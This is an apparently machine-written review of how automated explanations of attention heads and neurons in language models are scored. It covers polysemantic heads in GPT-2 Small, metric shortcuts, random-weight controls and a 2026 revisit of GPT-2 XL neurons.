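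These models are all larger than the ones Hayes and colleagues studied, and sinks also differ between families. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used a lower threshold of 30% and found sinks in 77% of heads in GPT-2 XL, 92% in Llama 2 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B. TinyLlama has the Llama 2 design, so the order of the families matches that of the IoU scores. Size seems to have a less consistent effect within a family. Llama 2 13B has slightly fewer sinks than the 7B model. Gu and colleagues state in one place that only Pythia shows clearly stronger sinks with size, but their appendix states that sinks grow with scale within families.

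Training choices can have a large effect even at a fixed size. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters in several ways, and found sinks in 65% of heads when the start marker had no fixed place and in 91% when it always came first. Llama-3.2-3B also had unusual training, since Meta pruned it from Llama 3.1 8B and trained the result to imitate larger models. The three decoders come from three different training programmes, and their scores would rise in order of size one time in six by chance.

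Other models provide some evidence on specialisation, but it is mixed. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* excludes attention sinks and sorts the remaining attention into twelve operations, mostly by distance. The median head's most common operation accounts for less than a quarter of its remaining attention, so the head doesn't appear specialised. However, a head that always finds a verb's subject would also look scattered by this measure, because subjects occur at many distances from their verbs.

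Sandoval-Segura and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on twelve measures of head activity. The models up to 7 billion parameters were similar, but the 14-billion-parameter model differed on most measures. The researchers suggest that larger models may learn to specialise their heads in different ways. Even if so, the change appears well above the size of Llama-3.2-3B, so it wouldn't explain a rise between 124 million and 3 billion parameters.

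## Heads that do several jobs

An attention head can have more than one function, and an explanation that covers only one misses some of the head's activity. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) inspected all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small and concluded that about 90% are polysemantic, meaning they do at least two different things. A person labelled the heads' functions and nobody scored the labels, but the finding limits how well a description of a single function can score.

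### Splitting a layer's output into features

Each of the twelve heads in a GPT-2 Small layer first computes an attention-weighted sum of value vectors, which has 64 numbers. Kissane and colleagues put the twelve sums side by side to make a vector $z$ of 768 numbers, and trained a sparse autoencoder on each layer to rebuild it:

$$z \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i .$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the fixed direction of feature $i$, and $f_i$ is how active the feature is, which is zero for nearly all features at any one token. Most layers had 24,576 features, with 3 to 21 active on average. Replacing a layer's real output with the rebuilt version kept 76% to 99% of the improvement in text prediction that the real output gives over an output of zero.

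These features belong to a layer, not to a head. But each direction $d_i$ consists of twelve slices, one for each head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head contributes. The share of feature $i$ that belongs to head $k$ is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j}\rVert} .$$

Suppose ten heads have slices of length 1, one has a slice of length 10 and one has a slice of length 30. The last head's share is 30/50, or 0.6. If all 12 heads contributed equally, each would have a share of about 0.083. Even a head's leading features can depend heavily on other heads. One of the leading features of head 7.9 (head 9 in layer 7, counting from zero) has a share of 0.49, so about half of it comes from the layer's other heads.

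### Labelling the heads

For each head, Kissane and colleagues took the ten features with the largest shares. Robert Krzyzanowski, a member of the team, then looked at the texts that activated each feature most, the earlier tokens that supplied the information, and the words that the feature promoted. If all ten features were closely related, the head was a candidate for having a single function.

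Only 14 heads (9.7%) met this standard. One was head 8.1, whose features all copy prepositions from earlier in the text. Another eight heads had one or two features that didn't fit, and four had features of exactly two kinds. In the first four layers, most features concerned single tokens or pairs of tokens. The middle layers had more abstract features, such as ones for phrases that give reasons, and the features in the last layer were again mostly about grammar.

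Most of the features in the inspection were readable, but no single description covered all ten features of a typical head. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) incorrectly cites the inspection as a failure to interpret more than 90% of GPT-2's heads.

### How subjective the labels are

The number of jobs depends on how broadly the annotator defines a job. Head 8.1 copies "with", "from", "for" and "to", and Krzyzanowski counted this as one job. All ten features of head 5.10 track the topic of a text and promote words related to it. He counted them as several jobs because some of the topics were unrelated, although the description "promotes words that fit the topic" would cover them all. Kissane and colleagues don't report a second person's labels, so nobody knows how often two annotators would agree.

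Misread or meaningless features could also make a head with one function look as if it had several. Two of the researchers rated 30 random features in each layer and found 80% interpretable on average, with a low of 60% in layer 8. Suppose every head had one job, but each of its ten features had an independent 20% chance of looking unrelated. Then only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of heads would appear to have a single job, which is close to the observed 9.7%. However, 57% of heads, about 82, would have just one or two odd features, and Krzyzanowski found only eight such heads. This kind of noise therefore can't explain most of the result.

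A head with several jobs can also be mistaken for a head with one, because ten features are a small sample. Features for one prominent job could fill the top ten, with those for other jobs further down the list. Kissane and colleagues therefore don't treat related features as proof of a single job, though they do treat unrelated features as evidence of several.

They tested some of the labels without using the autoencoders. The features of head 10.2 suggested two unrelated jobs: copying a digit from earlier in the text (as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8") and completing web addresses. They built a set of prompts for each job and switched off the heads in layer 10 one at a time. Switching off head 10.2 hurt performance the most on both sets. This is good evidence that head 10.2 does both jobs, but it covers only one head out of 130.

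The other test examined heads 5.1 and 5.5, which researchers already knew were induction heads. The features of head 5.1 mostly involved repeats of at least two tokens, as when a text contains A B C and later A B. On random repeated sequences, head 5.1 gave the token due to come next less than 0.3 of its attention when only one preceding token matched, and over 0.7 when the match was longer. Head 5.5 gave that token about 0.7 of its attention with only one matching token.

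Kissane and colleagues then took real examples of longer repeats and replaced the second A with a random token, so that only B still matched. Head 5.1's average attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43. "Continues repeated sequences" would fairly describe either head, and a test would need examples with a single matching token to tell them apart.

### What a second job does to a score

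As an invented example, suppose that head 10.2 is active on 50 of the 100 prompts in a test. It copies digits on 30 of those prompts (60%) and completes web addresses on the other 20 (40%). An explainer describes the digit job perfectly, and the scorer applies that description without error.

The scorer correctly answers "active" for the 30 digit prompts and "inactive" for the 50 inactive ones, but it misses the 20 web addresses. Precision is 1 and the negative predictive value is 50/70, so the head explanation score is 0.86. The true positive rate is only 30/50, so balanced accuracy is 0.80. If all 50 active prompts involve digits, the same description gets a perfect score on every measure:

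| Measure | Digit description, both jobs tested | Web description, both jobs tested | Digit description, only digits tested | Web description, only digits tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head explanation score | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.00 | undefined |

Both descriptions are true of the head. On the narrow test, one looks perfect and the other looks worthless.

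If one job accounts for a share $s$ of a head's activity, a perfect description of that job alone has a balanced accuracy of $(1+s)/2$, which is 0.60 for a head with five equally common jobs. A description that lists all five could score 1, but an explainer that has to complete one sentence about what the head does is unlikely to write such a list.

The vaguer description can score higher on balanced accuracy, as with the two explanations of head 519. "Short strings of digits and letters" would score 0.85 here if it covered both jobs but also fitted 15 of the 50 inactive prompts.

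Several methods for scoring heads use narrow tests. OpenAI's scorer takes a head's five strongest pairs of tokens, and if one job produces stronger attention than the others, all five pairs may come from that job. The children's stories that Hayes and colleagues used presumably contain few web addresses, so they would hardly test the job that head 10.2 does on web addresses.

Neo and colleagues' tests are narrow too, since each uses only prompts that excite one neuron, so a head's other jobs should do little to lower their scores. Incomplete explanations can't easily account for the low mean scores, which were between 0.574 and 0.650. If five of ten prompts are active and the scorer identifies just one of them, with no false alarms, the head explanation score is already 0.78. Many of GPT-4's explanations must therefore have led the scorer to label inactive prompts "active" or to miss every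 active prompt. Heads with several jobs also seem unlikely to explain the lower means in larger models, because the share of multi-category heads that Elhelo and Geva found did not rise with model size.

### Scores for smaller units

One way to explain a head that does several jobs is to split it up and explain each part. For each attention layer in Pythia 160M, He and colleagues trained a replacement that has about 6,000 small units instead of 12 heads. Each unit writes along a single direction, and only 64 are active at a time. Some units have narrow functions, such as handling abbreviations in parentheses or continuing repeated last names.

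GPT-4o explained 100 of the new units per layer from their eight strongest examples, then used each explanation to predict the unit's behaviour on four other strong examples and four random ones. It did this once for each unit's activity and once for the earlier tokens that contributed to it. He et al. compared the scores with those of attention-output autoencoder features in each of the 12 layers. The new units scored significantly higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons and significantly lower in 3, and the other 15 showed no significant difference. The two kinds of unit are therefore about equally easy to explain, and both scored lower in deeper layers. He et al. did not score the original heads.

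About half of these units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two and the rest from three or more, according to the paper's appendix, though the main text gives the share spread over several heads as only 25%. For example, one unit that continues repeated phrases containing "you" is split almost equally between two heads. Because many units span more than one head, averaging their scores wouldn't give a score for each head.

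Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices into simple components. In the attention layer they studied most closely, part of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, most query and key components had some weight in every head. The components were often easy to describe, such as one that responds to forms of "to be". However, their automatic labels missed some simple patterns, including that two components respond to the tokens just after the start of a text.

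A newer method for splitting weights gets better scores in a larger model. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested components of the output matrix of one attention layer in Qwen-3-8B. A language model had to pick the intruder from five texts, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. It was right 57% of the time with their main method, 60% with a simpler variant, and 22% with Bushnaq and colleagues' method. Cao and colleagues ran this comparison themselves, so a test by researchers with no stake in either method would be more convincing. Still, the gap shows how much a component's score depends on how the layer was divided.

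Cao and colleagues also split all the weight matrices of GPT-2 Small into components. In head 5.5, the short-repeat induction head, they found a query component for names and a key component for tokens that follow names. Removing this pair suppressed the head's induction pattern, so a head with a familiar label can contain parts with narrower functions.

The singular directions that Cho and colleagues explained in Llama 3.2-1B stay within one head, so they are closer to a breakdown of that head's jobs. The head that links "pumpkin" to "Halloween" has another pair of directions for places. The explainer described the query direction as "from [place]" (F1 score 0.85) and the matching key direction as company abbreviations, file extensions and locations (0.67). Cho and colleagues give a score of 0.143 for random predictions, but this is a very low baseline. Each test has 8 active examples and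 20 inactive ones, so answering "active" every time would score 0.44. *Beyond Components* (2025) also found directions with different functions inside one head, including one for the start of a sequence.

None of these studies scored whole heads and their parts on the same test, so it is unknown how much splitting a head improves the score. In the nearest comparison, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, compared 100 random autoencoder features with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote the explanations and predicted the activity of both, and the features scored significantly higher on average.

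Parts of heads would probably also score higher than whole heads, but some of the improvement would come from the choice of examples. The active examples for a digit-copying unit all involve copying digits, as in the narrow test above. Giving each job its own test can turn scores of 0.80 and 0.70 into two perfect scores without anyone learning more about the head.

A fairer test would combine the descriptions of a head's parts and use them to predict the whole head's activity on ordinary text. For head 10.2, the scorer would predict activity if either the digit description or the web-address description applied. If the combined description missed much of the head's activity, the head would have other jobs that the explained parts didn't cover. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) provides suitable parts for GPT-2 Small. It trains a separate autoencoder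 on each head and samples 100 features from each. It scores rules for one feature at a time, on the 100 texts that activate the feature most and 100 that don't activate it at all. Combining the rules for each head and testing them on unselected text would show how much of each head's activity they explain.

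## Whether scores measure the explanation or the scoring procedure

An explanation's score also depends on choices unrelated to the explanation, such as which texts the scorer sees and where the researcher cuts them. Recent studies have measured how much these choices matter, but most used sparse autoencoder features, so their numbers don't transfer to attention heads. Researchers could run most of the same tests on heads.

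### Repeating a test with different settings

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored features from Pythia 160M and Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model, and changed one part of the procedure at a time. They used four text collections, five random draws of ten excerpts that activate the feature strongly, two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini) and three rewordings of each explanation. For comparison, they also scored three autoencoder designs with everything else fixed.

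They repeated this for four kinds of score. "Simulation" is the correlation score that Bills and colleagues introduced. In "detection", the scorer decides whether a feature is active anywhere in an excerpt, and in "fuzzing" it decides whether highlighted tokens fit the explanation. "Purity" measures how far the feature's strongest activations are limited to the described concept. The table shows how much each choice contributed to the variance in scores, in percent:

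| Score and subject model | Text collection | Draw | Explainer | Wording | Autoencoder design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, Pythia | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Simulation, Apertus | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Detection, Pythia | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Detection, Apertus | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Fuzzing, Pythia | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Fuzzing, Apertus | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Purity, Pythia | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
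| Purity, Apertus | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

Such scores are often used to compare autoencoder designs, but design accounts for 3% or less in seven of the eight rows. The paper's main text gives some different percentages, but they lead to the same conclusion. Each row adds up to about 100%, so the shares leave out differences between individual features. They are percentages of the variance from these five sources, not of all the variance in scores.

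Some variation between text collections is expected, because a feature for computer code should behave differently on Wikipedia. But rankings also changed between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text. The ten features with the best simulation scores on the Pile and the ten best on C4 overlapped less than two random sets of ten would.

A feature's score should not depend on which excerpts are drawn. Van der Ben and colleagues measured consistency with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature gets the same score each time. For simulation scores, it was about zero across draws in both models, but across rewordings it was 0.86 in Pythia and 0.93 in Apertus. One feature got nearly identical explanations in all five draws, but its simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

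Part of this instability may be specific to the experiment. The mean simulation scores in Pythia for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. Each is an average over roughly 240 features, with a standard error of about 0.02, so chance variation among individual features can't explain these differences. Something that affected all the features at once must have differed between draws, and the paper doesn't identify it. However, a shift common to all features can't explain all of the instability, because it would leave their ranking unchanged, and the rankings changed too.

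Detection is the closest of the four scores to Neo and colleagues' test for heads, because both use a yes-or-no judgment about a whole text. Its mean in Pythia varied much less, from 0.611 to 0.629 across the five draws. That spread is about as large as the 0.017 gap between next-token neurons and random neurons in GPT-2 Large, and about a quarter of the 0.075 gap between GPT-2 Small and Large. The two scores have different scales, so the comparison is rough, but it is another reason to doubt the smaller gap.

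Scores for individual heads are probably unreliable even if only the ten test prompts change. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and luck alone would produce one of 0.17, as it does for a guesser on five active and five inactive prompts. Lasting differences between heads would then account for 28% of the variance (1 − 0.17²/0.2²). Averaging each head's score over five sets of ten prompts would raise this to about 66%. Neo and colleagues report only one set per neuron.

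The explainer's share of 5% to 11% may understate how much explainers matter, because Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini are similar in capability. A low score also doesn't show whether the explainer is at fault. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate features with no coherent pattern from features whose pattern the explainer missed. Three explainers describe each feature independently, and a person examines the examples, descriptions and scores. GPT-4's failure to describe induction heads would count as a missed pattern. Agreement between explainers might not have revealed this failure, because explainers can share biases, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge.

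### Scoring with a blank explanation

If a scorer does well without an explanation, its score is poor evidence that the explanation is good. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* tested whether a scorer can do this by training a language model with 22.7 million parameters to predict which tokens activate a feature. The model was trained on Neuronpedia's stored excerpts for 360 features of GPT-2 Small and tested on 100 other features.

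| Explanations in training | Explanations in the test | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.526 |
| Correct | From other features | about 0.16 |
| Correct | Blank | about 0.06 |
| Blank | Blank | 0.438 |

The scorer that was given no explanations reached 83% of the full score because of how Neuronpedia had prepared the excerpts. Most were 17 tokens long and centred on the token with the highest activation, so that token was ninth in 91% of the activating excerpts. A fixed rule that always predicts activity on the ninth token and nowhere else had a mean correlation of 0.73 over 500 features, higher than either trained scorer. When the scorer trained with explanations was tested on text cut at random places, its score fell to 0.193.

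The middle rows of the table show why shuffling explanations among heads is not a sufficient test. A scorer that has learned to use explanations does badly when they are wrong or missing, even though another scorer can do nearly as well without any. A sharp fall in the mean score after shuffling could therefore show that a scorer uses explanations, but not that it takes explanations to score well. Some of the fall could come from wrong explanations misleading the scorer, so researchers would also need a scorer trained without explanations as a baseline.

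Fuzzing has other shortcuts. Neuronpedia's program highlighted an average of 1.9 tokens in active excerpts and 3.6 in inactive ones, so a rule that only counts highlights had a balanced accuracy of 0.969. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token is highlighted reached 0.979. The language models that Neuronpedia used as scorers averaged only 0.838. The stored data don't include which tokens were highlighted, so the study used highlights reconstructed from the program's code. If the highlights in inactive excerpts had been in random positions instead, the centre rule would have scored 0.880, but the counting rule would have done just as well.

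The 2023 neuron scores have a related weakness. On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's predictions had a mean correlation of 0.160 with the true activations. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five most active excerpts first, and a rule that predicts constant activity throughout those five scored 0.227. GPT-4 didn't see this order, so it can't have used that rule. But the result shows that a scorer can achieve a good part of the correlation by distinguishing excerpts that strongly activate the neuron from those that don't, without identifying the right tokens within any excerpt.

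The language models showed little sign of using the centre shortcut. For each of three scorers, the study found 11 active excerpts whose centre token was not highlighted, and the scorer still accepted 9 or 10 of them. Eleven excerpts are too few to settle the question, and the models may still have used the counting shortcut.

Explanations also helped on text without the position shortcut. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, had a mean correlation of 0.331 when given the right explanations and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 0.194 and 0.019. The ranking of features by Jev's scores was similar on this text and on the stored excerpts, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Shortcuts may therefore distort the level of scores more than the ranking of features, although this comparison covered only 49 features.

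The exact shortcuts don't apply to Neo and colleagues' test, because their prompts contain no highlights and all end just before the neuron's word. Prompt length could be a shortcut instead, because the active prompts for some induction heads tend to be longer.

OpenAI's scorer for token pairs has a more obvious shortcut, the distance between the tokens. In a 64-token excerpt, tokens in a random pair are 21 positions apart on average, and only 3% of pairs link a token to the one just before it. For any head that mostly attends to nearby tokens, a rule that ranks close pairs above distant ones would get a high AUC. The 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL would supply 12,000 strong and weak pairs, probably enough to train a small scorer with blank explanations and test it on heads it hadn't seen.

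### Metrics that miss wrong explanations

A metric can give a wrong explanation a nearly perfect score even on well-prepared text. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has a perfect true positive rate because it covers all three pets, although it also covers the other three animals. "Dog" misses the cat but still has perfect precision. Intersection over union gives "pet" a score of 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

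They turned this into two checks, one that removes half of the correct labels at random, as if the explanation were too narrow, and one that adds incorrect labels, as if it were too broad. A reliable metric's score should fall clearly in both cases. Of 18 metrics and evaluation methods, only five passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve. AUC failed, as did correlation computed on a mixture of top and random excerpts, the method that Bills and colleagues used for neurons. OpenAI's head scorer combines AUC with a similar mixture of strong and random weak pairs.

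Oikarinen and colleagues excluded attention heads because they studied only units with a single activation value. But Neo and colleagues reduce a head to one yes or no per prompt, so similar checks are easy to apply to their printed score. A perfect explanation scores 1. The table shows what remains if it misses half of the active prompts, or if it wrongly covers as many inactive prompts as there are active ones:

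| Share of prompts on which the head is active | Misses half of the active prompts | Covers as many inactive prompts as active ones |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.99 | 0.75 |

The printed score would impose almost no penalty on an explanation that is too narrow if the head is rarely active. Neo and colleagues' 25% to 75% filter mostly avoids this case, but for a head active on 25% of prompts, missing half of those prompts still lowers the score by only 0.07. Their score therefore penalizes narrow explanations less than broad ones.

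Intersection over union passes both checks but can still give a high score to a program that always attends to the first token, so passing them doesn't make a metric sufficient.

### Explaining models with random weights

A model with random weights has learned nothing, so explanations of its parts should reveal no learned functions. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues tested how such explanations score. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several randomised versions of each. One version used Pythia's weights from before training. For the others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same average and spread, either including or excluding the embeddings. Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 features per autoencoder and scored the explanations,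 mainly by fuzzing.

The paper plots the scores by size and layer but doesn't report averages. In Pythia 6.9B, the curves for the trained and random versions overlap. The main text describes the random versions' scores as relatively low in small models such as Pythia 70M and closer to the trained versions' scores in larger ones. The appendix, however, emphasises the similarity between trained and random versions at every size, including 70M.

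The random versions scored well because their features were often simple. Even with random weights, a given word produces a similar pattern each time it appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to "small" or "trainers", and an explainer can easily describe that feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, such as those in phrases about economic development, but the scores did not reflect this difference.

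In a further control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a word a new random embedding. Explanations for this version scored near chance. The scorer probably wasn't relying on a highlighting shortcut, because similar shortcuts would have been available in this control too.

The scores rose with model size in both the trained and the random versions. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because the larger models had larger autoencoders, whose features may be more specific. Whatever the cause, a rise in explanation scores with size doesn't show that larger models have *learned* clearer features. The same caution applies to the higher program scores that Hayes and colleagues found in larger models.

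Elhelo and Geva ran a random-weight control for attention heads, and their relation scores clearly separated trained weights from random ones. Neo and colleagues report no such control. They could keep GPT-2's real prompts and next-token neurons but recompute each head's output with random value-output weights. GPT-4 would then explain when these randomized heads were active, and the usual test would score its explanations. A randomized head would still write different vectors for different words, so GPT-4 might find real patterns that had nothing to do with training.

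Running this control at each model size would also help explain why the mean score fell as GPT-2 grew. If the scores fell in the same way with random weights, the likely cause would be some part of the scoring procedure, such as the threshold for calling a head active. If they didn't, the cause would more probably be what the heads had learned.

### GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023 and 2026

Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers behind OpenAI's 2023 neuron study, returned to GPT-2 XL in October 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's 307,200 neurons in 2023. Using newer AI tools at the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have just one main meaning.

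The increase from 1.7% to 70% can't come from the neurons, because the subject model is the same. Sampling error is also small, since 70% of 500 has a 95% interval of roughly 66% to 74%. But the two percentages measure different things. The 1.7% is based on OpenAI's 2023 scores, which measured how well a description predicted a neuron's activations. It corresponds to about 5,200 neurons, roughly five times as many as scored at least 0.8, so it presumably reflects a lower cut-off. The 70% is the share of neurons judged to have one main meaning. A neuron could be judged that way and still get a low correlation, for example if its weaker activations follow a different pattern.

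Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar objection in the newsletter thezvi, writing that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not "apples-to-apples". The 90% comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, in which Cammarata judged that roughly nine in ten "neuron poles" have one main function. A pole seems to be either the positive or the negative activations of a neuron, which would make it a smaller unit than a whole neuron. Mowshowitz still considers the work a real advance.

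Cammarata argues that researchers often gave up too early when a neuron's examples looked unrelated. One neuron in an image model responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers had long cited it as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now describes it as a detector of pointed shapes. It also responds to pool tables, but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The negative examples matter because a broad enough description can cover almost any set of pictures.

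The 70% also depends on how often Cammarata's method finds a meaning that isn't there. GPT-4o often described patterns in attention heads that Elhelo and Geva's judges couldn't see. If Cammarata's method had GPT-4o's error rates, a reported 70% would mean that about 58% of the neurons had a visible pattern. Its error rates may be much lower, and applying the method to neurons with random weights would give an estimate of how often it finds false meanings.

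Cammarata also writes that bigger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, but in the 2023 study, explanation scores fell as the subject model grew. Both could be right, because a narrow meaning such as "righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative" may be clear to an expert with good tools but hard for a 2023 explainer to identify.

These percentages all concern neurons, and nobody has published a similar re-examination of attention heads. But applying Cammarata's argument to heads might change some of their labels. For example, the annotator counted the topic-related features of head 5.10 in GPT-2 Small as several functions.

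Attention heads may not have one main meaning, even if most neurons do. A neuron writes along a single direction, whereas a head in GPT-2 Small can write in 64 independent directions, so it can much more easily perform unrelated functions. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that researchers can guarantee a complete picture even of a neuron, since what it does may depend on which other neurons are active.
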